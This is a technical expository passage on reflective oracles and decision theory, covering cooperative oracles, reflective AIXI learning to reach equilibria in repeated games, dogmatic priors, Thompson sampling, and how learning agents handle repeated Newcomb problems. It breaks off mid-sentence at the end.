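Scott Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposed choosing among reflective oracles by how well the agents do. His series of posts on the idea starts with *Cooperative oracles introduction* (2017). Roughly, a cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that makes the outcome of each game *Pareto optimal* among the outcomes that reflective oracles allow, meaning no other allowed outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

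His example is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other cooperates. Any shared probability p is consistent, so an ordinary reflective oracle may select any of them, including p = 0. With the payoffs used here, each player's average payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which rises steadily from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. A cooperative oracle must select p = 1, so both programs cooperate.

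This result depends on the programs. Garrabrant notes that Pareto optimality only chooses between consistent outcomes, and the programs still do what their code specifies. For two causal agents from the 2015 construction, mutual defection is the only consistent outcome, so they get 1 each even with a cooperative oracle. In the stag hunt, the oracle does have a choice, and it would select the equilibrium in which both causal agents hunt the stag. In hawk–dove, Pareto optimality doesn't single out an equilibrium, even if the agents ask different questions. The three equilibria give payoffs of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 2/3 each, and switching between any two makes one agent worse off.

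To study which programs do well with such an oracle, *Cooperative Oracles* gives each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't consider itself exploited. The player must have an acceptable response to whatever the others do, and these responses must meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem then ensures that some outcomes are in every player's fair set, and the procedure selects a Pareto optimum among them. Such an optimum exists because we can keep only the outcomes in every fair set that are best for player 1, then the best of those for player 2, and so on.

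The post uses a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. If both players consider themselves exploited whenever the other gets more, the outcomes fair to both are those in which they cooperate with equal probability, and the best of these is full cooperation.

In a second example, both players are greedier. Each wants to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give 1.1 to itself and 0.8 to the other. If a player gets less than 1.1, it insists that the other get less than 0.8, by a tenth of its own shortfall. The two players' demands are incompatible, but solving the two conditions together has each cooperating about 77% of the time and getting about 0.77, which is far better than mutual defection. The gradual penalty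 is useful because players with different ideas of fairness lose something but not everything. Each player still has to decide what it considers fair, which Garrabrant regards as a wide open problem.

The procedure can also fail when there is an onlooker. *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* adds a third player who makes no choices but wants the two prisoners to do badly. Every change that helps the prisoners hurts this player, so every outcome becomes Pareto optimal, and the prisoners may defect again. A reflective oracle covers all programs at once, and for every program with some utility function there is another with the opposite one, so ordinary Pareto optimality would rule nothing out.

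Garrabrant's solution counts a player's losses only when the player who gains depends on that player. A program depends on another if it asks the oracle about it, directly or through a chain of other programs. A change counts as an improvement for a player if that player gains, nobody it depends on loses, and the actions of everyone who doesn't depend on it stay the same. The prisoners don't depend on the onlooker, so the onlooker can't block their cooperation. For finitely many players, there is always an outcome that allows no such improvement. The proof first settles the games whose players depend only on each other, then holds their actions fixed while it settles the actions of players who depend on them.

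With infinitely many players, there may be no optimal outcome, so the post also includes limits of optimal outcomes. These limits can be poor. In one example, every player in an endless chain wants to output 1, but the outcome in which none of them does still qualifies.

The notion of dependence is the weakest part of the construction, and Garrabrant calls it clunky. A comment on the post changes the example so that the onlooker must give one of the prisoners a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility. The prisoners' payoffs now depend on the onlooker, so all three belong to one game, and any probability of cooperation is again acceptable if it is the same for both prisoners. According to the reply, the prisoners should indeed ignore the onlooker, but nobody had found a way to make them do so.

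*Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* (2018) extended the existence proof from players' strategies to oracles, but the results still required each player's strategy to respond continuously to the others. Garrabrant has since written that he does not plan to return to the subject.

Cooperative oracles also make the objection about coordination harder to answer, because the agents now have to share an oracle that someone or something chose for their benefit. A procedure that reached such outcomes without this choice would help, and *Distributed Cooperation* reports one for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of a game. The existence of that procedure does not explain why causal agents should follow it.

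### Changing the programs instead

Programs can also be written to depend less on which oracle they get. Suppose a program cooperates with a probability 0.01 higher than its opponent's, up to a maximum of 1. When two copies meet, any probability below 1 would require each to cooperate more often than the other, so full cooperation is the only consistent outcome, and every reflective oracle produces it. However, the program can be exploited slightly, because it still cooperates 1% of the time against an opponent that always defects. According to a comment on *Cooperative Oracles*, the series grew out of an attempt to find a program that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and is never exploited, or to prove that none exists.

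*Reflective oracles and superationality* takes a similar approach, using programs that look for joint improvements. Each program asks the oracle for both players' probabilities, to within a small error. If a small shift in both probabilities would benefit both players, the program makes its own part of the shift with a small probability. The oracle can't give an answer that would immediately lead to a shift, so the only consistent outcomes are those from which no small joint improvement is possible.

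In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out mutual defection, but it also makes the program cooperate with an opponent that always defects, because no small shift from that outcome helps both players. To avoid this, a second version defects whenever its expected payoff is clearly below what it could guarantee itself. Two copies of this version reach an approximately Pareto optimal outcome that is no worse for either than mutual defection, without needing a shared coin. Requiring a higher payoff can make mutual defection a consistent outcome again, as happens when each copy requires at least 2 and mutual defection gives 1.

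The stag hunt is harder for these programs than the prisoner's dilemma. If both copies hunt hare, a small shift towards stag makes both worse off, so they can stay there. Small joint improvements only become possible once both hunt stag with probability above 3/8, or one does with probability above 3/4. The post suggests a program that raises its own probability of hunting stag to 3/8 even at a loss, which is enough for two copies to end up both hunting stag. With a partner that only makes small joint improvements, the program has to raise its own probability to 3/4. If the partner hunts hare no matter what, the program gets 3/4 on average instead of the 3 it would get by hunting hare.

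## Reflective AIXI in repeated games: when play converges to equilibrium

The agents described so far don't learn. Each makes a single choice, and its world program already contains the other players with their true probabilities. AIXI starts without such a program and must learn about its environment from experience. Leike and colleagues gave AIXI a reflective oracle, so that its hypotheses can include other agents of its own kind, and studied how several of these agents play against each other over many rounds.

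### The class of environments and its mixture

The *class of reflective environments* is defined relative to a fixed reflective oracle O. Every oracle machine that reads a history and an action and outputs a percept defines an environment in the class. If the machine sometimes runs forever, O completes its output probabilities so that they sum to 1. The class includes all computable environments, as well as environments that contain agents with access to O.

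As with ordinary AIXI, a prior w gives each environment in the class a positive weight, and the agent predicts with the weighted mixture ξ. The usual simplicity weights sum to less than 1, so ξ leaves some probability unassigned. But an oracle machine can output percepts with the probabilities in ξ, and O completes this machine like any other. Leike and colleagues call the completed mixture ξ̄ and show in Proposition 20 that it is also in the class.

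The weights need some care. Bayes' rule divides by the probability that the mixture gave to the percepts so far, and here the divisor comes from the completed mixture. After a history h, the weight of an environment ν is

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(past percepts | past actions) / ξ̄(past percepts | past actions).

The machine for ξ therefore needs numbers from ξ̄, which is the completion of that same machine. This doesn't make the definition circular, because the machine only needs ξ̄ for histories shorter than the current one, and it can get these numbers by querying the oracle about its own description.

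It follows that ξ̄ gives every sequence of percepts at least w(ν) times the probability that ν gives it. If the true environment has a prior weight of 0.001, for example, it can never make the agent's observations more than 1,000 times as probable as the mixture makes them. This bound is enough for the usual convergence theorem. Whatever policy the agent follows, the value it expects from that policy converges to the true value with probability 1. (A policy's value here is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.)

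### The optimal policy

Other agents can have true hypotheses about this agent only if its choices, as well as its predictions, are computable with O. Theorem 22 in the same paper guarantees this: for every environment in the class, some oracle machine computes an optimal policy.

The machine first estimates the best achievable value after each action. It can do this to any desired accuracy by searching all plans that cover a limited number of rounds, since distant rewards hardly count. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the rounds after the first 44 carry less than 1% of the total weight.

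Two actions might have exactly the same value, and no estimate of finite accuracy would reveal the tie. The policy therefore chooses as the 2015 agent does, by querying O once about a machine that compares the two values, so it may randomise at a tie. A deterministic optimal policy always exists, but Leike and colleagues note that such policies are typically not computable with O.

*Reflective AIXI* is the agent that follows this policy for the mixture ξ̄. Because ξ̄ is in the class, Theorem 22 applies, so an oracle machine can compute reflective AIXI's policy (Corollary 24). A computable game combined with any number of reflective AIXIs is therefore also an oracle machine. For each player, the game and the other players form a single *subjective environment*, which is guaranteed to be in the class and have positive prior weight, whereas ordinary AIXI has no such guarantee.

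### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, learn about each other by Bayes' rule, and always choose what is best given their beliefs. They showed that play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use.

The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains each player's best response to a prior giving every strategy in the class positive weight. A player's best strategy depends on its prior, which has to cover the other players' best strategies, and those depend on their own priors. Wyeth and colleagues explain why very small and very large classes don't help. If each player's class contains only that player's strategy from some Nash equilibrium, all beliefs are true but the players have nothing to learn.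 The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy positive weight.

Before reflective oracles, only toy examples were known to work. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The strategy π_t cooperates for t rounds or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The strategy π_∞ never defects first. Game theorists call strategies that punish a single defection forever *grim triggers*.

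Suppose each player knows that the other uses one of these strategies but not which one. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best response is to do the same. Until then, a player only has to choose when to defect first, and the class includes a strategy for every choice. The class therefore contains a best response to any prior over its strategies.

Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, destroys this property. Against a mixture that includes tit-for-tat, the best response might be to defect once, watch the reaction, and then return to cooperation, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this. The reflective class avoids this problem because it contains all computable strategies, including tit-for-tat, and also the best responses of Bayesian players whose priors cover the whole class.

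### Three results and their assumptions

How the players end up depends on what else they know and how they choose, as well as on whether they have a grain of truth.

| What the players know | How they choose | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's policies | Optimally | A subgame perfect equilibrium from the first round |
| The game, but not each other's policies | Optimally, given their beliefs | Play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium |
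| Neither the game nor the policies | By Thompson sampling | Each player is an ε-best responder with probability tending to 1 |

Theorem 25 in the paper by Leike and colleagues covers players who know everything. It concerns *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others after every possible history, including those that never occur. The definition looks circular because each player's optimal policy depends on its subjective environment, which contains the other players' optimal policies. The proof resolves this as the one-shot construction does, with programs that refer to each other and query the oracle instead of running each other.

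For repeated matching pennies, Leike finds only one such equilibrium, in which both players randomise evenly in every round. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has more than one. Permanent defection by both players is subgame perfect. So is π_∞ for both players if they are patient enough. With a discount factor of δ, a player who defects against π_∞ gets 1 now and 1/4 in every later round, for a value of

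(1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 1/4 = 1 − 3δ/4.

Cooperating forever has a value of 3/4, which is at least as good as defecting if δ is 1/3 or more. Theorem 25 doesn't favour either equilibrium. As in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on the oracle.

### Bayesian players who know the game

Players usually don't know each other's policies. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" convergence in this case for Bayesian players who all know the game and know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, later judged that the 2016 paper had neither stated nor proved this fully correctly. It lacked an explicit class of strategies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues add that the players needn't know that the others are Bayesian.

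Wyeth and colleagues' own proof covers a fixed game that the players repeat forever. Each player sees what the others do and knows its own payoffs, but doesn't need to know anyone else's. The proof uses a mixture ζ over all policies computable with O, built much like ξ̄, and each player models every opponent as ζ. The best response to these beliefs is also computable with O, so ζ gives it positive weight, and Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold.

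Their Theorem 21 then states that for every ε above 0, with probability 1, there is a time after which play is ε-close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating. Here, ε-close means that events have nearly the same probabilities as in the equilibrium, so the players' policies may still differ from the equilibrium strategies after histories that never occur.

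In matching pennies, the players therefore learn to randomise, although a Bayesian player, like the causal agent in Death in Damascus, never gains anything by randomising. When heads and tails have equal expected payoffs, a player could just as well always pick heads, but it would then be easy to predict. No policy in the reflective class can apply this rule reliably, because it would have to recognise exact ties.

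Wyeth and colleagues say that the players randomise approximately evenly in each round if the discount factor is close to 0. Patient players have less reason to be careful in any single round, since losing one game in a thousand by mistake barely changes their total.

### A prior that experience never corrects

If the players don't know the game, being Bayesian isn't enough to guarantee that play converges to equilibrium. Leike and colleagues show this with a *dogmatic prior*, which makes the agent nearly certain that deviating from a particular policy would bring reward 0 forever.

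A dogmatic prior can be built from an ordinary mixture ξ and any computable policy π. Each environment ν in ξ gets a punishing version, which behaves exactly like ν while the agent follows π but gives reward 0 forever after the agent first departs from it. The prior puts total weight ε on the original environments and 1 − ε on the punishing versions. As long as the agent follows π, each environment and its punishing version assign the same probability to every percept, so experience never changes the ratio between the two groups' total weights.

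The agent then compares two numbers. Departing from π is worth at most

ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε,

while following π is worth whatever the agent has learned to expect from it. With ε = 0.01, the agent sticks to π for as long as it expects more than 0.01.

In one example, two reflective AIXIs with such priors play matching pennies without knowing it, using coins with sides α and β. Player 1's prior protects the policy that repeats ααβ forever, and player 2's prior protects the policy that always shows α. The coins match in two rounds out of three, so player 1, who wins 1 for each match, earns 2/3 on average and player 2 earns 1/3. Against the other's current policy, player 1 could win every round by always showing α, and player 2 could do so by repeating ββα. Neither ever deviates, because each expects far more than ε from continuing its protected policy.

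Both players have a grain of truth, because the dogmatic prior still gives each environment at least ε times its original weight, including the real game with the real opponent. Their predictions about actual play are also right. Player 2, for example, expects to win about a third of the time and does. They are wrong only about actions they never take, like the agent in the world with the $20 and $15 payments, whose counterfactual model undervalued the $20 action. Giving the true world positive weight doesn't correct this kind of mistake.

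Even a sensible designer could end up with such a prior. Leike points out that AIXI's simplicity prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and some choices make the prior dogmatic. A convergence theorem for Bayesian players in unknown games would therefore need further assumptions about the prior.

Knowing the game removes the problem in this example. A player who knows it is playing matching pennies also knows it can win half the time by flipping a fair coin, whatever the opponent does, so it would never accept 1/3. As Leike explains, the construction needs hypotheses in which the agent is threatened with permanent zero reward, and no matching pennies opponent can carry out that threat.

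### Thompson sampling

A Bayesian agent with a dogmatic prior never explores because exploring looks too dangerous. *Thompson sampling* makes it explore by changing how it chooses. The agent keeps the same prior and updates it in the same way, but it doesn't plan with the whole mixture. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for a while, as if it were certainly the true one.
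3. Update the weights and draw again.

The second step lasts until only a small fraction of the future's discounted weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, the agent keeps to its plan for 44 rounds. The fraction shrinks towards 0 over time, so the agent keeps to later plans for longer.

Suppose player 2 in the example above switches to Thompson sampling, and the true environment keeps a weight of 1%. The probability that the player never draws the true environment in 500 draws is about 0.7%. After drawing it, the player plays ββα and starts to win. The punishing environments gave these wins probability 0, so the first win rules out all of those environments.

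Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean* for the reflective class, meaning that in every environment in the class, the expected gap between the best achievable value and the value of the agent's policy tends to 0. Theorem 28 in the paper by Leike and colleagues covers games in which every player's policy is computable with O and asymptotically optimal in mean. In these games, for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1.

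The proof is short. Each player's subjective environment is in the class, so the player's expected gap tends to 0, and a gap that is small on average is rarely large. If the expected gap is 0.001, for example, the probability that the gap exceeds 0.01 is at most a tenth. The players don't need to know the rules, or even that there are other players. Leike adds that they can use different discount functions and draw new environments at different times.

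Wyeth and colleagues also require a prior whose weights sum to 1 and which an oracle machine can compute to any accuracy. If the weights sum to less than 1, as AIXI's usual simplicity weights do, the first step sometimes fails to produce an environment. Completing the mixture doesn't help, because the agent needs the separate weights.

Leike concludes that Thompson samplers playing matching pennies must both randomise almost evenly most of the time. Each player could get 1/2 by flipping a fair coin, so an ε-best responder gets at least 1/2 − ε. The two values add up to 1, so neither can be above 1/2 + ε. If one player's choices were far from even, the other would have a profitable response.

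The equilibrium is weaker than the one in Theorem 25, because the players don't learn what would happen after histories they never see. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable in an unknown game.

An asymptotically optimal agent can also do badly because of an irreversible mistake. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent's policy with the best policy from the current history onwards, not with what the agent could have achieved from the start. If the agent explores and falls into a trap where every policy gets 0, the gap between its value and the optimal value is 0 from then on, even though a cautious Bayesian agent might have avoided the trap.

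### Equilibrium without cooperation

Knowing that play converges to equilibrium doesn't let us predict much about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Leike says that two Thompson samplers need not end up cooperating, because permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

The grim-trigger class shows how much the prior matters, even for ordinary Bayesian players who know the game. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and nobody has defected yet. If a player defects now and not one round later, it gains 1/4 in this round, whatever the opponent does. But it loses 3/4 in the next round if the opponent would otherwise have cooperated in both. Let s be the probability that the opponent would have done so. Defecting now is then better than waiting one round only if

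1/4 > 0.9 × s × 3/4,

which requires s to be below about 0.37.

If both players give π_∞ a prior probability of 0.9, s never falls below 0.9. Waiting another round is always better, so both players cooperate forever.

Now suppose that both players give π_0, which always defects, a prior probability of 0.99. A player who cooperates in the first round loses 1/4 if the opponent is π_0. Otherwise the player gains at most 4.25, measured in first-round rewards, because the best case is that both cooperate forever. The expected loss is about 0.25 and the expected gain is at most about 0.04, so both players defect in every round.

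The game, the class of hypotheses and the decision rule are the same in both cases, and each player's prior gives positive weight to what the other does. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and players who expect either one bring it about by acting on that expectation.

Thompson sampling removes some of this dependence on the prior, but its exploration can destroy cooperation. When a Thompson sampler faces π_∞, one of its hypotheses is that the opponent cooperates no matter what. This hypothesis predicts the same percepts as π_∞ until the sampler defects, so its weight never falls while both cooperate. With probability 1, the sampler eventually draws this hypothesis and defects. The real opponent then defects forever, and the sampler's best response is to defect too. The sampler still satisfies the definition of asymptotic optimality, but it earns 1/4 per round instead of the 3/4 it could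 have earned.

Against tit-for-tat, a player who has defected can restore cooperation by cooperating for one round at a payoff of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675, compared with 0.25 for permanent defection. A Thompson sampler that faces tit-for-tat therefore ends up cooperating most of the time.

When these agents cooperate, they do so because it affects the opponent's later choices. This is ordinary causal reasoning and works the same way whether or not the opponent is a copy. It gives no reason to cooperate in a final round or in a game played only once.

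### Two impossibility theorems

Wyeth and colleagues explain why their theorems don't contradict two earlier results that seemed to show that learning players could not reach equilibrium in general.

John Nachbar's result concerns repeated games like matching pennies, in which no action is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does, and in which it is an advantage to see the opponent's action before choosing. (The prisoner's dilemma is not such a game, because defecting is always better.) In these games, no class of policies has all four of the following properties:

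- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry*: the class still contains a policy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- *Purity*: there is a fixed ε above 0 such that, for every randomised policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class only takes actions to which the randomised policy gives a probability above ε.
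- *Consistency*: each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

The reflective class has the other three properties but lacks purity. To prove this, Wyeth and colleagues list all oracle machines as T₁, T₂, ... and define a policy that does the opposite of T_t in round t. The policy queries the oracle on whether T_t would output 1 with probability above 1/2 after the current history, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list. If one is T₁₀, for example, the action it takes in round 10 has probability 0 under the new policy.

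The new policy is an oracle machine, so it is also on the list. When it reaches its own entry, it behaves like the liar machine and outputs 1 with probability 1/2. The reflective class can include such a policy, which a class of deterministic policies could not, only because the oracle randomises.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's theorem is harder to dismiss. They add small random numbers from a continuous distribution to the payoffs. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same value, given its beliefs. With the altered payoffs, this has probability 0, so the players don't randomise. They then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict, and in either case they don't converge to a Nash equilibrium.

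Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers. This is correct, but it only shows that the two theorems cover different games. A number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never computable, so a game whose payoffs are changed by such numbers almost always falls outside their theorem.

Their other reply explains why the same argument fails for the games their theorem does cover. The players' mixtures include machines that sometimes run forever, and the oracle determines how these machines are completed. This gives the oracle enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two sides of the coin exactly equal in value. Foster and Young's argument requires beliefs to stay fixed while the payoffs change. With a reflective oracle, the beliefs depend on the oracle's table, which already has to be consistent with what the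 players do under each computable set of payoffs. The reply is convincing as mathematics, but it makes the players' ability to learn to randomise depend on their shared oracle, which the theorem takes as given.

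## What reflective AIXI learns from repeated Newcomb problems

Reflective AIXI can learn to predict everything it sees and still be wrong about actions it never takes. With a dogmatic prior, such mistakes kept two players of matching pennies from collecting easy winnings. In a repeated Newcomb problem, they can earn the agent a million dollars a round.

Suppose reflective AIXI faces a new pair of boxes in every round. Before each round, the predictor runs the agent's policy on the history so far and puts the million in the opaque box if the policy one-boxes. After choosing, the agent sees what the opaque box held. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that reflective AIXI faces a realizable learning problem. The environment containing this predictor is in the agent's environment class. The calculations for reflective AIXI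 below are worked out here from Leike and colleagues' definitions, while the later theorems about simpler learners are published results.

### Two hypotheses that never disagree

In the true environment, called the *prediction hypothesis* here, the opaque box's content depends on what the agent's policy does at this point in the history, and the action only determines which boxes the agent empties. A rival, the *action hypothesis*, has no predictor. Under this hypothesis, the opaque box holds the million if the agent takes one box and nothing if the agent takes both.

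The rival environment belongs to the class. A percept cannot depend on a later action, but the agent sees inside the box only after choosing, so the contents can depend on the choice. Wyeth and Hutter's example of the simplest possible environment is a similar one, in which each percept copies the action just before it.

| | Payoff if the agent takes one box | Payoff if the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
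| **Prediction hypothesis, policy one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Prediction hypothesis, policy two-boxes** | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Action hypothesis** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A deterministic agent always takes the action its policy specifies, so it only ever sees $1 million after taking one box or $1,000 after taking both. The two hypotheses agree about these cases. They disagree about cases where the agent's action differs from its policy, such as taking both boxes when the policy is to take one, but these never occur. Both hypotheses therefore assign the same probability to each percept the agent receives, and Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights at its prior value no matter how many rounds the agent plays.

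Kusum proves a related result about pure prediction. If certain bits of a sequence follow a computable rule, such as copying the previous bit, the reflective predictor's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 at those places, even if no computable process generates the other bits. Given a record of choices and boxes, the predictor would learn that the box matches the choice. But the result covers only the sequence that actually occurs, and both hypotheses fit that sequence.

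The prior therefore decides what the agent does. Suppose for now that the agent cares only about the current round, and let v be the action hypothesis's share of the two hypotheses' joint weight. If the action hypothesis is true, one-boxing pays $999,000 more. If the prediction hypothesis is true, the content is already fixed and one-boxing pays $1,000 less. The agent one-boxes if

v × 999,000 > (1 − v) × 1,000,

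which means that v is above 1/1000.

With v = 0.01, the agent one-boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000,000 in every round. With v = 0.0001, it two-boxes and gets $1,000 in every round. Neither agent sees any evidence that would change v. The first agent gets more money because it gives enough weight to a false hypothesis, and it would two-box if it were certain of the truth.

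The agent can't settle the question with a planned experiment either. If it decided to take both boxes in round 100 to see whether the million was still there, that decision would be part of its policy, so the predictor would foresee it and leave the box empty, as the action hypothesis implies.

### Which hypothesis is simpler?

AIXI's usual prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each additional bit in its description. The agent one-boxes when the action hypothesis has more than 1/999 of the prediction hypothesis's weight, which is true as long as the action hypothesis is at most nine bits longer. At ten bits, its relative weight is 1/1024, so the agent two-boxes.

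If the world contains only boxes, the action hypothesis is probably much shorter than the prediction hypothesis. It needs one rule linking the box's content to the choice, whereas the prediction hypothesis has to describe the agent's prior, its planning and its calls to the oracle. But a simpler program, in which the box is always full, also fits every round that a one-boxer plays, and like the prediction hypothesis it recommends taking both boxes. This program counts against the action hypothesis because the 1/1000 threshold applies to that hypothesis's share of all the remaining weight. To meet the threshold, the rule linking content to choice must add few enough bits, which depends on the programming language behind the prior.

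Seeing more of what the predictor does favours the prediction hypothesis. Suppose the agent has watched the predictor fill boxes for a thousand other players, always before they chose. A short program that produces these observations already contains a predictor, and can apply the same procedure to the agent's own box. The action hypothesis needs an exception for that one box. If the agent is later shown footage of the money going in the day before, the action hypothesis can account for it by generating footage to match the agent's choice, but that makes the program longer.

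People have argued online about whether ordinary AIXI would two-box, mostly because they disagree about its simplicity prior. One side says that an AIXI with good knowledge of physics will favour programs in which the opaque box's content is settled before the choice. When AIXI tries both actions on each such program, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. A program in which the choice determines the content would need something like magic, so the simplicity prior gives it less weight.

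The other side replies that AIXI's programs can simulate events out of chronological order. They receive the action as an input and can use it to set the predictor's behaviour, as long as the agent sees no sign of that behaviour before it chooses. They argue that the extra rule might add fewer than a hundred bits to a program, and that a long run of correct predictions would make up for the added length.

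The conclusion depends on how much longer we assume a program must be if the action itself determines the box's content and the program must also account for the rest of the world. For a deterministic agent, evidence can't make up for the extra length. A long run of correct predictions counts against programs in which the content is unrelated to the choice, but not against a program that computes the choice beforehand. If making the action determine the content really takes close to a hundred bits more than such a program, the agent two-boxes, since ten bits would already be enough.

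A better argument for one-boxing applies to ordinary AIXI. No program in its class can compute AIXI's choices in general. If those choices vary in a way that no simpler rule captures, every program that fixes the box's content in advance keeps making mistakes, while the action hypothesis never does. This argument fails with a reflective oracle, because the class then contains the true predictor, which doesn't make mistakes either. Adding the true predictor to the class can therefore lead the agent to two-box and miss the million.

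### Exploration the predictor cannot foresee

The agent can distinguish the two hypotheses if it sometimes acts on a coin flip that the predictor can't foresee. Suppose it one-boxes with probability 0.99 and takes both boxes otherwise. Prediction and choice then differ in about one round in 50 with a sampling predictor, and about one in 100 with a threshold predictor. The action hypothesis assigns probability 0 to any such round, so a single mismatch permanently rules it out.

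A weaker version of the action hypothesis, in which the box matches the choice 98% of the time, takes a little longer to rule out. When a coin flip makes the agent take both boxes, a sampling predictor has still filled the opaque box with probability 0.99. Under the weaker version, the probability of a full box in this case is only 0.02, so each time the agent finds one, the odds in favour of that version fall by a factor of about 50. If the odds start even, two such rounds are enough to make them too low for the agent to one-box.

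After that, an agent that cares only about the current round takes both boxes, except when it occasionally explores. The sampling predictor adjusts, and the agent's average income falls from about $990,000 a round to about $11,000. Thompson sampling, which makes players of matching pennies learn to play well, leads to the same result here if the agent draws a new environment each round. The agent one-boxes only when its draw favours the action hypothesis, so its behaviour is random and soon produces a mismatch.

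The coin flips have to be unpredictable. If the predictor can work out the agent's exploration schedule, such as every hundredth round, the box is always full when the agent takes one box and always empty when it takes both. This rules out the program in which the box is always full, but not the action hypothesis, so predictable exploration can encourage one-boxing.

### What simpler learners converge to

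In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study much simpler agents in similar problems. These agents estimate the value of each action in each state, without using hypotheses about the world. They update the estimates from the rewards they receive and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. The environments resemble standard ones in reinforcement learning, except that the rewards and the next state can also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

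The motivating example is a self-driving car. In a trial that randomly makes the car careful or aggressive each day, other drivers don't know which to expect, and careful driving may look best. If the car is always careful and people know this, they may cut in front of it more often. The trial measures the effect of careful driving while other drivers' expectations stay the same. Similarly, a learner that explores at random measures the value of two-boxing while the prediction stays the same.

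Bell and colleagues study a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and taking the transparent box adds 5. The predictor makes its prediction by sampling from the learner's policy. They prove that if a learner's policy converges, the learner chooses almost only the actions it rates highest in the long run, and its estimates become accurate for every action, then the final policy is ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is to take both boxes, which earns 5 a round, although always one-boxing would earn 10.

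A second theorem covers learners whose estimates become accurate only for actions they take infinitely often. Such a learner may settle on any policy whose chosen actions are all equally good, whatever it believes about the actions it doesn't choose. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner that stops exploring early can therefore keep one-boxing because it underrates two-boxing, as reflective AIXI does when it gives the action hypothesis enough weight.

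These theorems identify the policies a learner can converge to, but it may not converge. In a symmetric Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. Bell and colleagues point out that an *ε-greedy* learner, which takes its top-rated action except in a small fraction ε of rounds, never mixes evenly, so it can't converge. In an uneven version where the ratifiable policy is also the best one, they found that a learner with smoother choice probabilities reliably reached it, as long as its randomness faded slowly enough.

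A less obvious case of Newcomb's problem, worked out here from their definitions, involves an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 that rates each action by its average reward so far. While the learner mostly one-boxes, it earns about 10 a round, and an occasional trial of two-boxing usually pays 15. This can lift two-boxing's average above 10. The learner then switches to two-boxing, which now pays about 5, so two-boxing's average falls and the learner switches back. That average stays near 10 only if rewards of 15 and 5 are about equally common, so each trial leads to roughly one more round of two-boxing.

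This learner takes both boxes in only about 2% of rounds. If ε shrinks towards 0, so does this share, although the learner keeps switching and its policy never converges. A theorem by Bell and colleagues on long-run frequencies allows this outcome. But the learner can also get stuck taking both boxes if bad luck early on pushes one-boxing's average payoff below 5, because the box is then usually empty on the rare occasions when it tries one-boxing.

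Learners also do well if the predictor foresees the action itself, including any random element, with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues note that this makes the problem an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. With their payoffs and accuracy α, taking one box brings 10α on average and taking both brings 5 + 10(1 − α), so one-boxing is better if α is above 0.75. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that basic learners in a robot version of Newcomb's problem learned the action with the highest expected utility. The best action depends on whether the predictor foresees the action itself or only the policy. Bell and colleagues consider predicting only the policy more realistic for AI, since someone with a program's source code may know the probability of each action without knowing which one the program will randomly pick.

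### Scoring policies, and what counts as learning well

A learner can avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision under uncertainty in which an agent doesn't put a probability on everything it is unsure of, and judges a policy by its worst case among the possibilities it can't weigh. In their Newcomb problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability

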